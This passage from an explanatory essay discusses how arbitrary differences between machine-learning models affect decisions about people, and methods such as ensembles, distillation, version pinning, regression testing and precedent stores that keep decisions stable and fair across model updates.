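Suppose two applicants both have an average score of 80%, which is 30 points above the threshold. Small alterations move the first applicant's scores by 5 points on average and the second's by 22. Subtracting these from 30 gives consistency scores of 25 and 8. If the lender sends cases with consistency scores below 10 to a reviewer, only the second applicant's case is reviewed, because her score depended more on details that should hardly matter.

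The check can fail by letting a wrong prediction through, which the paper calls audit risk, or by sending a correct one to a reviewer, which it calls audit cost. In tests on fine-tuned language models, checking an ensemble let through far fewer wrong predictions than checking a single model, but referred moderately more cases. On some datasets, audit risk came close to zero. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a case that is consistent across the whole Rashomon set will probably be consistent across a small ensemble too. The proof doesn't cover cases that are inconsistent across the set, which are the ones a lender would worry about.

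These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right, which can be far from true, as the asylum figures from Miami show. If reviewers disagree as much as the models did, the outcome of a referred case depends on which reviewer happens to get it rather than on which model happened to be chosen.

### An experiment in college admissions

When officials make the final decision, arbitrary differences between models may or may not affect the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this on real decisions in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring test scores and wanted another way to help its staff handle a growing number of applications.

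Two models predicted whether an applicant would be admitted. Both used the same method and the same kinds of facts, such as grades, essays and activities, but the first learned from one year of past decisions and the second from two. On one set of applications, the first model had an 87% chance of ranking a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one, and the second had an 88% chance. On another set, the chances were 81% and 82%.

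The university converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10, each covering a tenth of applicants. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points. They disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. This let the researchers test the effect of a lower score without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

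Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score the officers saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers were following the scores. Applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model had a better chance of admission, but seeing the higher score had no clear effect on officers' decisions about them either.

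This is good evidence that the choice of model didn't decide most outcomes, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but raising an applicant's chance from 4% to 5% would still increase it by a quarter. Some of the disagreement between the models may also reflect real changes in admissions from one year to the next.

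The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored small differences. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. If the officers mostly ignored the scores, the result is weak evidence about institutions where staff rely on them.

The university also used the scores in an unusually loose way. They helped staff decide which applications to read first or more closely, but no score admitted or rejected anyone. The officers were experienced, had recommendation letters that the models didn't use, and were free to use their own judgment. If the university had instead read only applications with a score of 6 or more, an applicant with a 4 from one model and a 7 from the other would have been read or automatically rejected depending on which model it used. No officer could have corrected the rejection. Most applicants whom the pymetrics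 models didn't recommend were in this position.

Even when people make the decision, they may follow the score more closely. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, though judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. They also cite an experiment in which people supervising an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An institution that relies on human review should therefore test its own staff, and can use the method from the admissions experiment.

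The experiment also didn't test whether two officers would have made the same decision about the same applicant. Officers who aren't swayed by the scores could still disagree with each other as often as the models do.

### Whether an ensemble is one more arbitrary choice

A lender that uses an ensemble of 101 models could have trained a different 101, so a rejected applicant can argue that the ensemble is as arbitrary as a single model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* acknowledges that two small ensembles from the same training process can give the same person different answers.

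But the choice of ensemble affects far fewer people than the choice of a single model. If 70% of the possible models would approve someone, two single models give that person opposite answers 42% of the time, while two ensembles of 101 models almost never do. As ensembles grow, they converge on the answer that most models from that training process would give, whichever seeds the developer used. Cases where the models are still split almost evenly can go to a reviewer.

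This reply deals only with chance in training. A lender that trains decision trees and one that trains neural networks can each build a very large ensemble and still reach opposite answers about the same person, because each ensemble converges on the majority prediction of the models its own training process produces. Reconciling each lender's models separately wouldn't necessarily make the two lenders agree either. But a developer can give reasons for using a particular type of model or set of records, and an applicant can dispute those reasons, whereas nobody can give her a reason for using one random seed rather than another.

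## Keeping decisions stable across updates

A lender that resolves the differences among this year's models may face new differences when it retrains next year. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. A company that replaced one with the other would turn about 5% of its results from right to wrong with no gain in accuracy.

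The company could avoid every negative flip by never updating, but it would then keep all the old version's mistakes.

### Training the new version to resemble the old one

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's scores. Engineers have mostly used it to copy large models into smaller ones, but an old version can also act as the teacher for its replacement. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proposed a method that works like this for a lender:

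1. Take each past borrower's outcome (100% if she repaid, 0% if she defaulted) and the old version's score for her.
2. Mix the two, giving the outcome a weight of $\lambda$ and the old score a weight of $1-\lambda$.
3. Train the new version to predict these mixtures instead of the outcomes alone.
4. Repeat with values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Among the versions at least as accurate as an ordinarily retrained model, keep the one with the least churn.

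If a borrower repaid, the old version scored her at 40% and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 70%. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\lambda\, e_{y_i} + (1-\lambda)\, g(x_i)\big)\cdot \phi(h(x_i))$$

Here $g$ is the old version, $h$ is the new one and $e_{y_i}$ is the recorded outcome. The term $\phi$ gives each possible answer a penalty that grows as the new version assigns that answer a lower probability.

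Jiang and colleagues prove that this is approximately equivalent to minimising the new version's errors while keeping its churn under a fixed limit. In the ideal case, the best model under such a limit is itself a mixture:

$$h^*(x) = \lambda^* p(x) + (1-\lambda^*)\, g(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true chance of repaying. "Churn" in this proof means the average distance between the two versions' scores, because that is easier to work with than reversed decisions. Even a small distance can reverse a decision near the threshold.

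The mixture can also preserve old mistakes. Suppose people with a certain kind of file repay 70% of the time, but the old version scores them at 40% and refuses them. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the new version scores them at 55% and refuses them again. It approves them only if $\lambda$ is at least two thirds, which raises their score to at least 60%.

In the experiments, the old version learned from 1,000 examples and the new one from those plus 1,000 more. Compared with ordinary retraining, distillation cut churn from 6.3% to 4.4% on income records and from 18.2% to 9.0% on electricity data, with no loss of accuracy.

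Jiang and colleagues tested a 2016 method that copies the old version only where it was right. On the income records, its churn was 6.6%, slightly higher than with ordinary retraining. One reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence against a score. If the old version gives a borrower a 60% chance of repaying and she defaults, the 60% may still have been correct.

Yan and colleagues take a middle course called focal distillation. They copy the old version everywhere, but more strongly where it was right, by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

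$$\sum_{i}\big[\alpha + \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{old version right about } i)\big]\; D\big(h(x_i), g(x_i)\big)$$

$D$ is the distance between the two versions' outputs. The weight $\alpha$ applies to every case, and $\beta$ applies only to those the old version got right. On a large collection of photographs, this method cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

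Positive flips also fell, as they must when negative flips fall and accuracy barely changes. The error rates imply that ordinary retraining corrected the old version's mistakes on 6.4% of the images, while focal distillation corrected them on only 2.1%. With focal distillation, more of the new version's mistakes were therefore ones the old version had also made. This hardly matters for photographs, but if the cases are people who apply every year, more of those wrongly refused will be wrongly refused again.

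### Running both versions

Adam and colleagues keep the old version and choose between the two for each case. Their simplest rule uses the new version's answer only if the new version is more confident than the old one. If the old version gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying and the new one gives her a 65% chance of defaulting, she is still approved. A stricter rule also requires the new version to have been more confident on average throughout its training.

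The table gives negative flips as a share of test cases. All the methods were about as accurate as ordinary retraining, or better.

| Task | Ordinary retraining | Distillation | Ensembles | Choosing between versions (stronger rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| News topics | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Film reviews | 6.4% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Small photographs | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

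The ensembles had up to seven models per version, so choosing between two single models also took much less computation. It still doubles the computation for each decision compared with running one model. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger rule prevents about as many positive flips as negative ones. They also tested only a single update. After a second update, the company would have to decide whether "the old version" means the last model it trained or the combination it was using.

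Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, blend the outputs of the old and new versions. A small extra network, the gate, sets the weight of each version based on the new version's internal state. The gate is trained to make the final answers correct, so it learns to give more weight to the old version where the new one tends to fail. On three language tasks, an upgrade to a larger model produced negative flips in 2.2%, 4.1% and 2.7% of cases. The gate cut these to 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.7% at almost the same accuracy. But a simple equal-weight average of the two versions cut them to 1.1%, 1.7% and 1.0%, so most of the benefit came from keeping the old version in use.

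*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) avoids running two models by averaging their weights into a single model. This requires both versions to have the same structure.

### Successors for language models

Developers often fit a language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the main model unchanged. When the main model is updated, they have to retrain the adapter, and some answers get worse even if the task and training procedure stay the same. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a further round of training to reduce this. It starts from the new version's adapter and checks each token the adapter predicts. It then trains the adapter towards the new version's probabilities where the token is right and towards the old version's where the token is wrong. This reduced negative flips, where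 a right answer becomes wrong after an update, by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

Echterhoff and colleagues also want versions to stay consistent when both are wrong, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. That is a good reason to keep a writing assistant's behavior stable, but consistency doesn't help someone who is the subject of a wrong decision and can't work around it.

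An update that teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions may also make it decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate threshold for declining. It sets the threshold using held-out images to limit how many correct answers the model loses.

### Freezing a version until it retires

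Most of these methods require access to a model's weights or scores, which customers of hosted language models usually lack. The simplest option for these customers is to pin a version by requesting a specific model ID instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a different model.

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

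These periods can be shorter than the process that depends on the model. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on November 30. A school that began marking essays with it in September would have had to switch before the end of the school year. Sunkavalli found that switching between Sonnet versions could shift marks considerably, but didn't test Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic now recommends.

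Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's API version of October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so customers can no longer use that setting to reduce variation between runs. The company keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again someday, but customers can't rely on that. An organisation that needs the same model for years is safer with one it can download and run itself.

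### Checking a new version before release

Software engineers keep a regression suite, a set of past cases that they rerun before each release to see whether anything has broken. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, adapt this practice for businesses that rely on hosted language models:

1. Write a "production contract" that says what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
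2. Sort the test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and run each one several times.
3. Compare the result for each category with its threshold. If any falls short, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone has reviewed it.

One proposal for a coding assistant would require over 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the required format, and no code to violate security rules. Separate thresholds stop an improvement in one category from hiding a failure in another.

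They tried this by hand on 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Password and database functions stayed fairly stable, but results on tasks with structured output varied a lot between models. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day, which they took as a sign that the provider had silently changed something. But they ran each prompt only three to five times. If a model's code passes 80% of the time, five runs in a row will all pass about a third of the time, so chance could easily explain the failure.

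Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and small test suites make such thresholds even less reliable. Suppose a gate requires a 95% pass rate and a new version's true rate is 90%. The version will still get through 39% of the time with 20 independent tests, but less than 1% of the time with 200.

Even if both versions have the same pass rate, a release check should list any cases that only the old version passed, so that someone can review them before the update goes live.

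Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. They would also report how often the type of outcome changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g$ sorts each request by what the system did, such as answering, abstaining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. This is churn applied to outcome types. If an assistant used to approve 30 of 1,000 test requests for refunds and now sends those 30 to staff, the rate is 3%. A refund that rose from £20 to £200 would not count as a change, so Abbas and colleagues also check whether the answers are correct.

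### Rewriting the instructions

If a new version fails its tests, the business can often fix the failures by rewriting its prompts. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how their company, Tursio, did this for a tool that turns questions into database searches. The tool's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. One problem was that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When asked about a trend "over time", it no longer sorted the results by date unless the prompt told it to. Yang and colleagues found that updates could break unwritten requirements like this one.

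Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company keeps revising prompts until the tests pass. It recognised that passing existing tests doesn't show readiness for other questions, and built another set of 110 from real customer use. Rewriting a prompt is also an update, and can change answers that nobody tested.

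### Trying to predict which cases will get worse

If a company could tell which correct answers an update was likely to make wrong, it could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested several warning signs, including measures of a single version, such as its confidence in its answer, and comparisons between versions, such as how much the update changed each token's probabilities. The tests covered five updates within model families, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

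No signal worked best everywhere. The new version's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparisons between versions added more on harder mathematics and programming, but which comparison helped depended on the update. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best one alone.

Even the successful results are less useful than they look. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence distinguished a randomly chosen negative flip from a randomly chosen unharmed case 82–85% of the time when both came from questions the old version had got right. Without that restriction, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Low confidence is a general sign of mistakes, and among questions the old version got right, every mistake by the new version is a negative flip. Across all questions, low confidence also picks out those that both versions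 get wrong. In practice, a company rarely knows in advance which questions the old version would get right.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. In the three examples they highlight, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips, but only one example showed a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and they chose the signal after seeing the results. The other attempts lost too many of the new version's correct answers. The five updates had raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, so the old version was often a poor fallback.

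The models were small, dated from 2023 to 2025, and did not use extended reasoning, so newer models may behave differently. But most of the signals require access to the model's weights, so many customers couldn't use them even if they worked. For now, companies have to test each update rather than rely on a general warning signal.

### Past decisions as precedents

Courts keep their decisions fairly stable by following earlier cases, even as the judges change. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, suggests using cases similarly to give an AI system's written principles a more definite meaning. He borrows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, or an ambulance coming to help someone with a heart attack. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because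 the definitions need interpreting too. But once a court has allowed the ambulance, people can make a good guess about whether it would allow a fire engine.

An organisation could apply this idea by keeping a store of decided cases. When its models or staff disagree about a case, an experienced reviewer decides it and records the facts, the decision and the reasons. The language model then receives the most similar past cases with each new file, and developers rerun all the stored cases before switching versions. This would reduce alignment discretion, and the store would outlast any particular model. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that people can often agree about a case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Reviewers with different priorities could therefore build up a shared set of precedents.

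Lai and colleagues tried a much cruder version for companies that can't keep the old model running. They saved the old model's outputs for some past inputs, then gave each new input the output saved for the most similar past input. This preserves the old model's mistakes along with its correct outputs. A store of precedents should hold only decisions that a person has checked, and should mark any later found to be wrong so that new versions stop following them.

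The results would also depend on the software that finds similar cases. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the individual searches that get worse when one search model replaces another. An agency could therefore change its decisions by updating its search software, even if it kept the same language model and precedents. Caputo leaves open which decisions should count as precedents and how much weight each should have. Nobody has tested his proposal yet, so a store of checked cases is easier to justify as a set of regression tests than as a substitute for judgment.

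### Which changes to accept

The main objection to all this is that stability preserves old mistakes. How serious that is depends on which decisions an update would change.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency has a model that is 90% accurate and a new version that is 92% accurate. Caseworkers have determined the right answers for a random 10,000 of last year's 100,000 claims. The two versions disagree on 800 of these 10,000 claims.

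| Kind of claim | Claims checked | Wrongful refusals fixed | Wrongful payments fixed | New wrongful refusals | New wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7,000 | 160 | 100 | 25 | 15 |
| Carers | 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 60 | 50 | 180 | 40 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **300** | **200** | **230** | **70** |

The agency would like to accept the 500 corrections and block the 300 new mistakes, but when the two versions disagree on next year's claims, it won't know which changes are corrections. It will still know each claim's type and whether the new version would pay or refuse it.

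The agency should use the new version for employees and carers, where it is right in 390 of 470 disagreements, and keep the old version for the self-employed, where the new one is right in only 110 of 330. Among employees and carers, the new version would refuse 200 people whom the old one would pay, and 50 of those refusals would be wrong. The agency could have caseworkers check all 200 before refusing anyone. It can let the 270 changes from refusal to payment go through, since 240 are right and a mistaken payment does less harm to the claimant than a mistaken refusal.

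The table compares the policies without that extra check, assuming next year's claims resemble the checked ones. The old version made 600 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful payments.

| Policy | Mistakes per 10,000 claims | Wrongful refusals | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Always follow the new version | 800 | 530 | 800 |
| Keep old decisions unless the new version is better on that kind of claim | 690 | 410 | 470 |
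| Switch everyone after six months' notice (first year) | 900 | 565 | 400 |

Always following the new version is cheap and simple, and an agency with no checked claims may have little choice. But it would treat self-employed claimants worse to improve the average. The third policy, which is close to Perry's rule for following earlier decisions, produces the fewest mistakes here. Having caseworkers check the 200 refusals would reduce the number of mistakes to 640 if the caseworkers were always right.

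The weakness of this approach is that small groups may never produce enough evidence. Suppose the versions disagree about eight claims from foster parents, and the new one is right about six. A fair coin would do at least that well about one time in seven, so the agency can't be sure that the new version is better. If it keeps the old version by default, foster parents will continue to be affected by that version's mistakes. Having a person decide all eight claims would be fairer. The agency should also choose the kinds of claim before looking at the results, because if it tries enough ways of dividing the claims, some group will seem to do better under the new version by chance.

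Notice gives people time to adjust, which matters most to those who acted on the agency's advice about the old rule, but it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Across 100,000 claims, a six-month delay would leave about 1,500 people without money that the new version would have correctly paid them. The agency can avoid much of this harm by applying the third policy, making changes in claimants' favour immediately, and giving notice only of changes that could leave people worse off.

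This plan also requires the old version to stay available for claims from the self-employed. If a provider hosts that version and is about to retire it, the agency will have to send more of those claims to caseworkers or find another model.

### People the old version wrongly refused

A better model helps next year's claimants, but about 6,000 of last year's 100,000 claimants were wrongly refused and still don't have their money. The agency can easily help the 600 in the checked sample because it already knows who they are. To find the others, it can run the new version on all of last year's refusals.

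At the rates in the table, the new version would approve about 3,700 of the people refused, and 3,000 of them would qualify. Caseworkers should check these files before paying. At half an hour each, that would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The agency should include the self-employed in this check, even though the new version is worse at deciding their claims. It would pick out about 1,000 of their refusals, 600 of which were wrong, and that rate is high enough to justify reviewing them.

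Both versions wrongly refuse the other 3,000 people. Comparing the versions won't find them, so the agency should also write to everyone it refused and explain how to ask for a review. To do any of this, the agency must have kept each file and decision, along with the version that made the decision.

The new version will also reject some cases that the agency paid last year. The agency has much less reason to reopen these, because people have probably spent the money in good faith and some of the new rejections would be wrong. It could leave past payments alone, check the doubtful cases, and give notice before stopping any future payments.

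Private companies usually have a weaker duty to revisit past decisions, but a lender can still write to rejected applicants whom its new model would approve and invite them to reapply. This costs little and may bring in good customers. An employer has usually filled the post by then, so it can only invite rejected applicants to apply for the next one.
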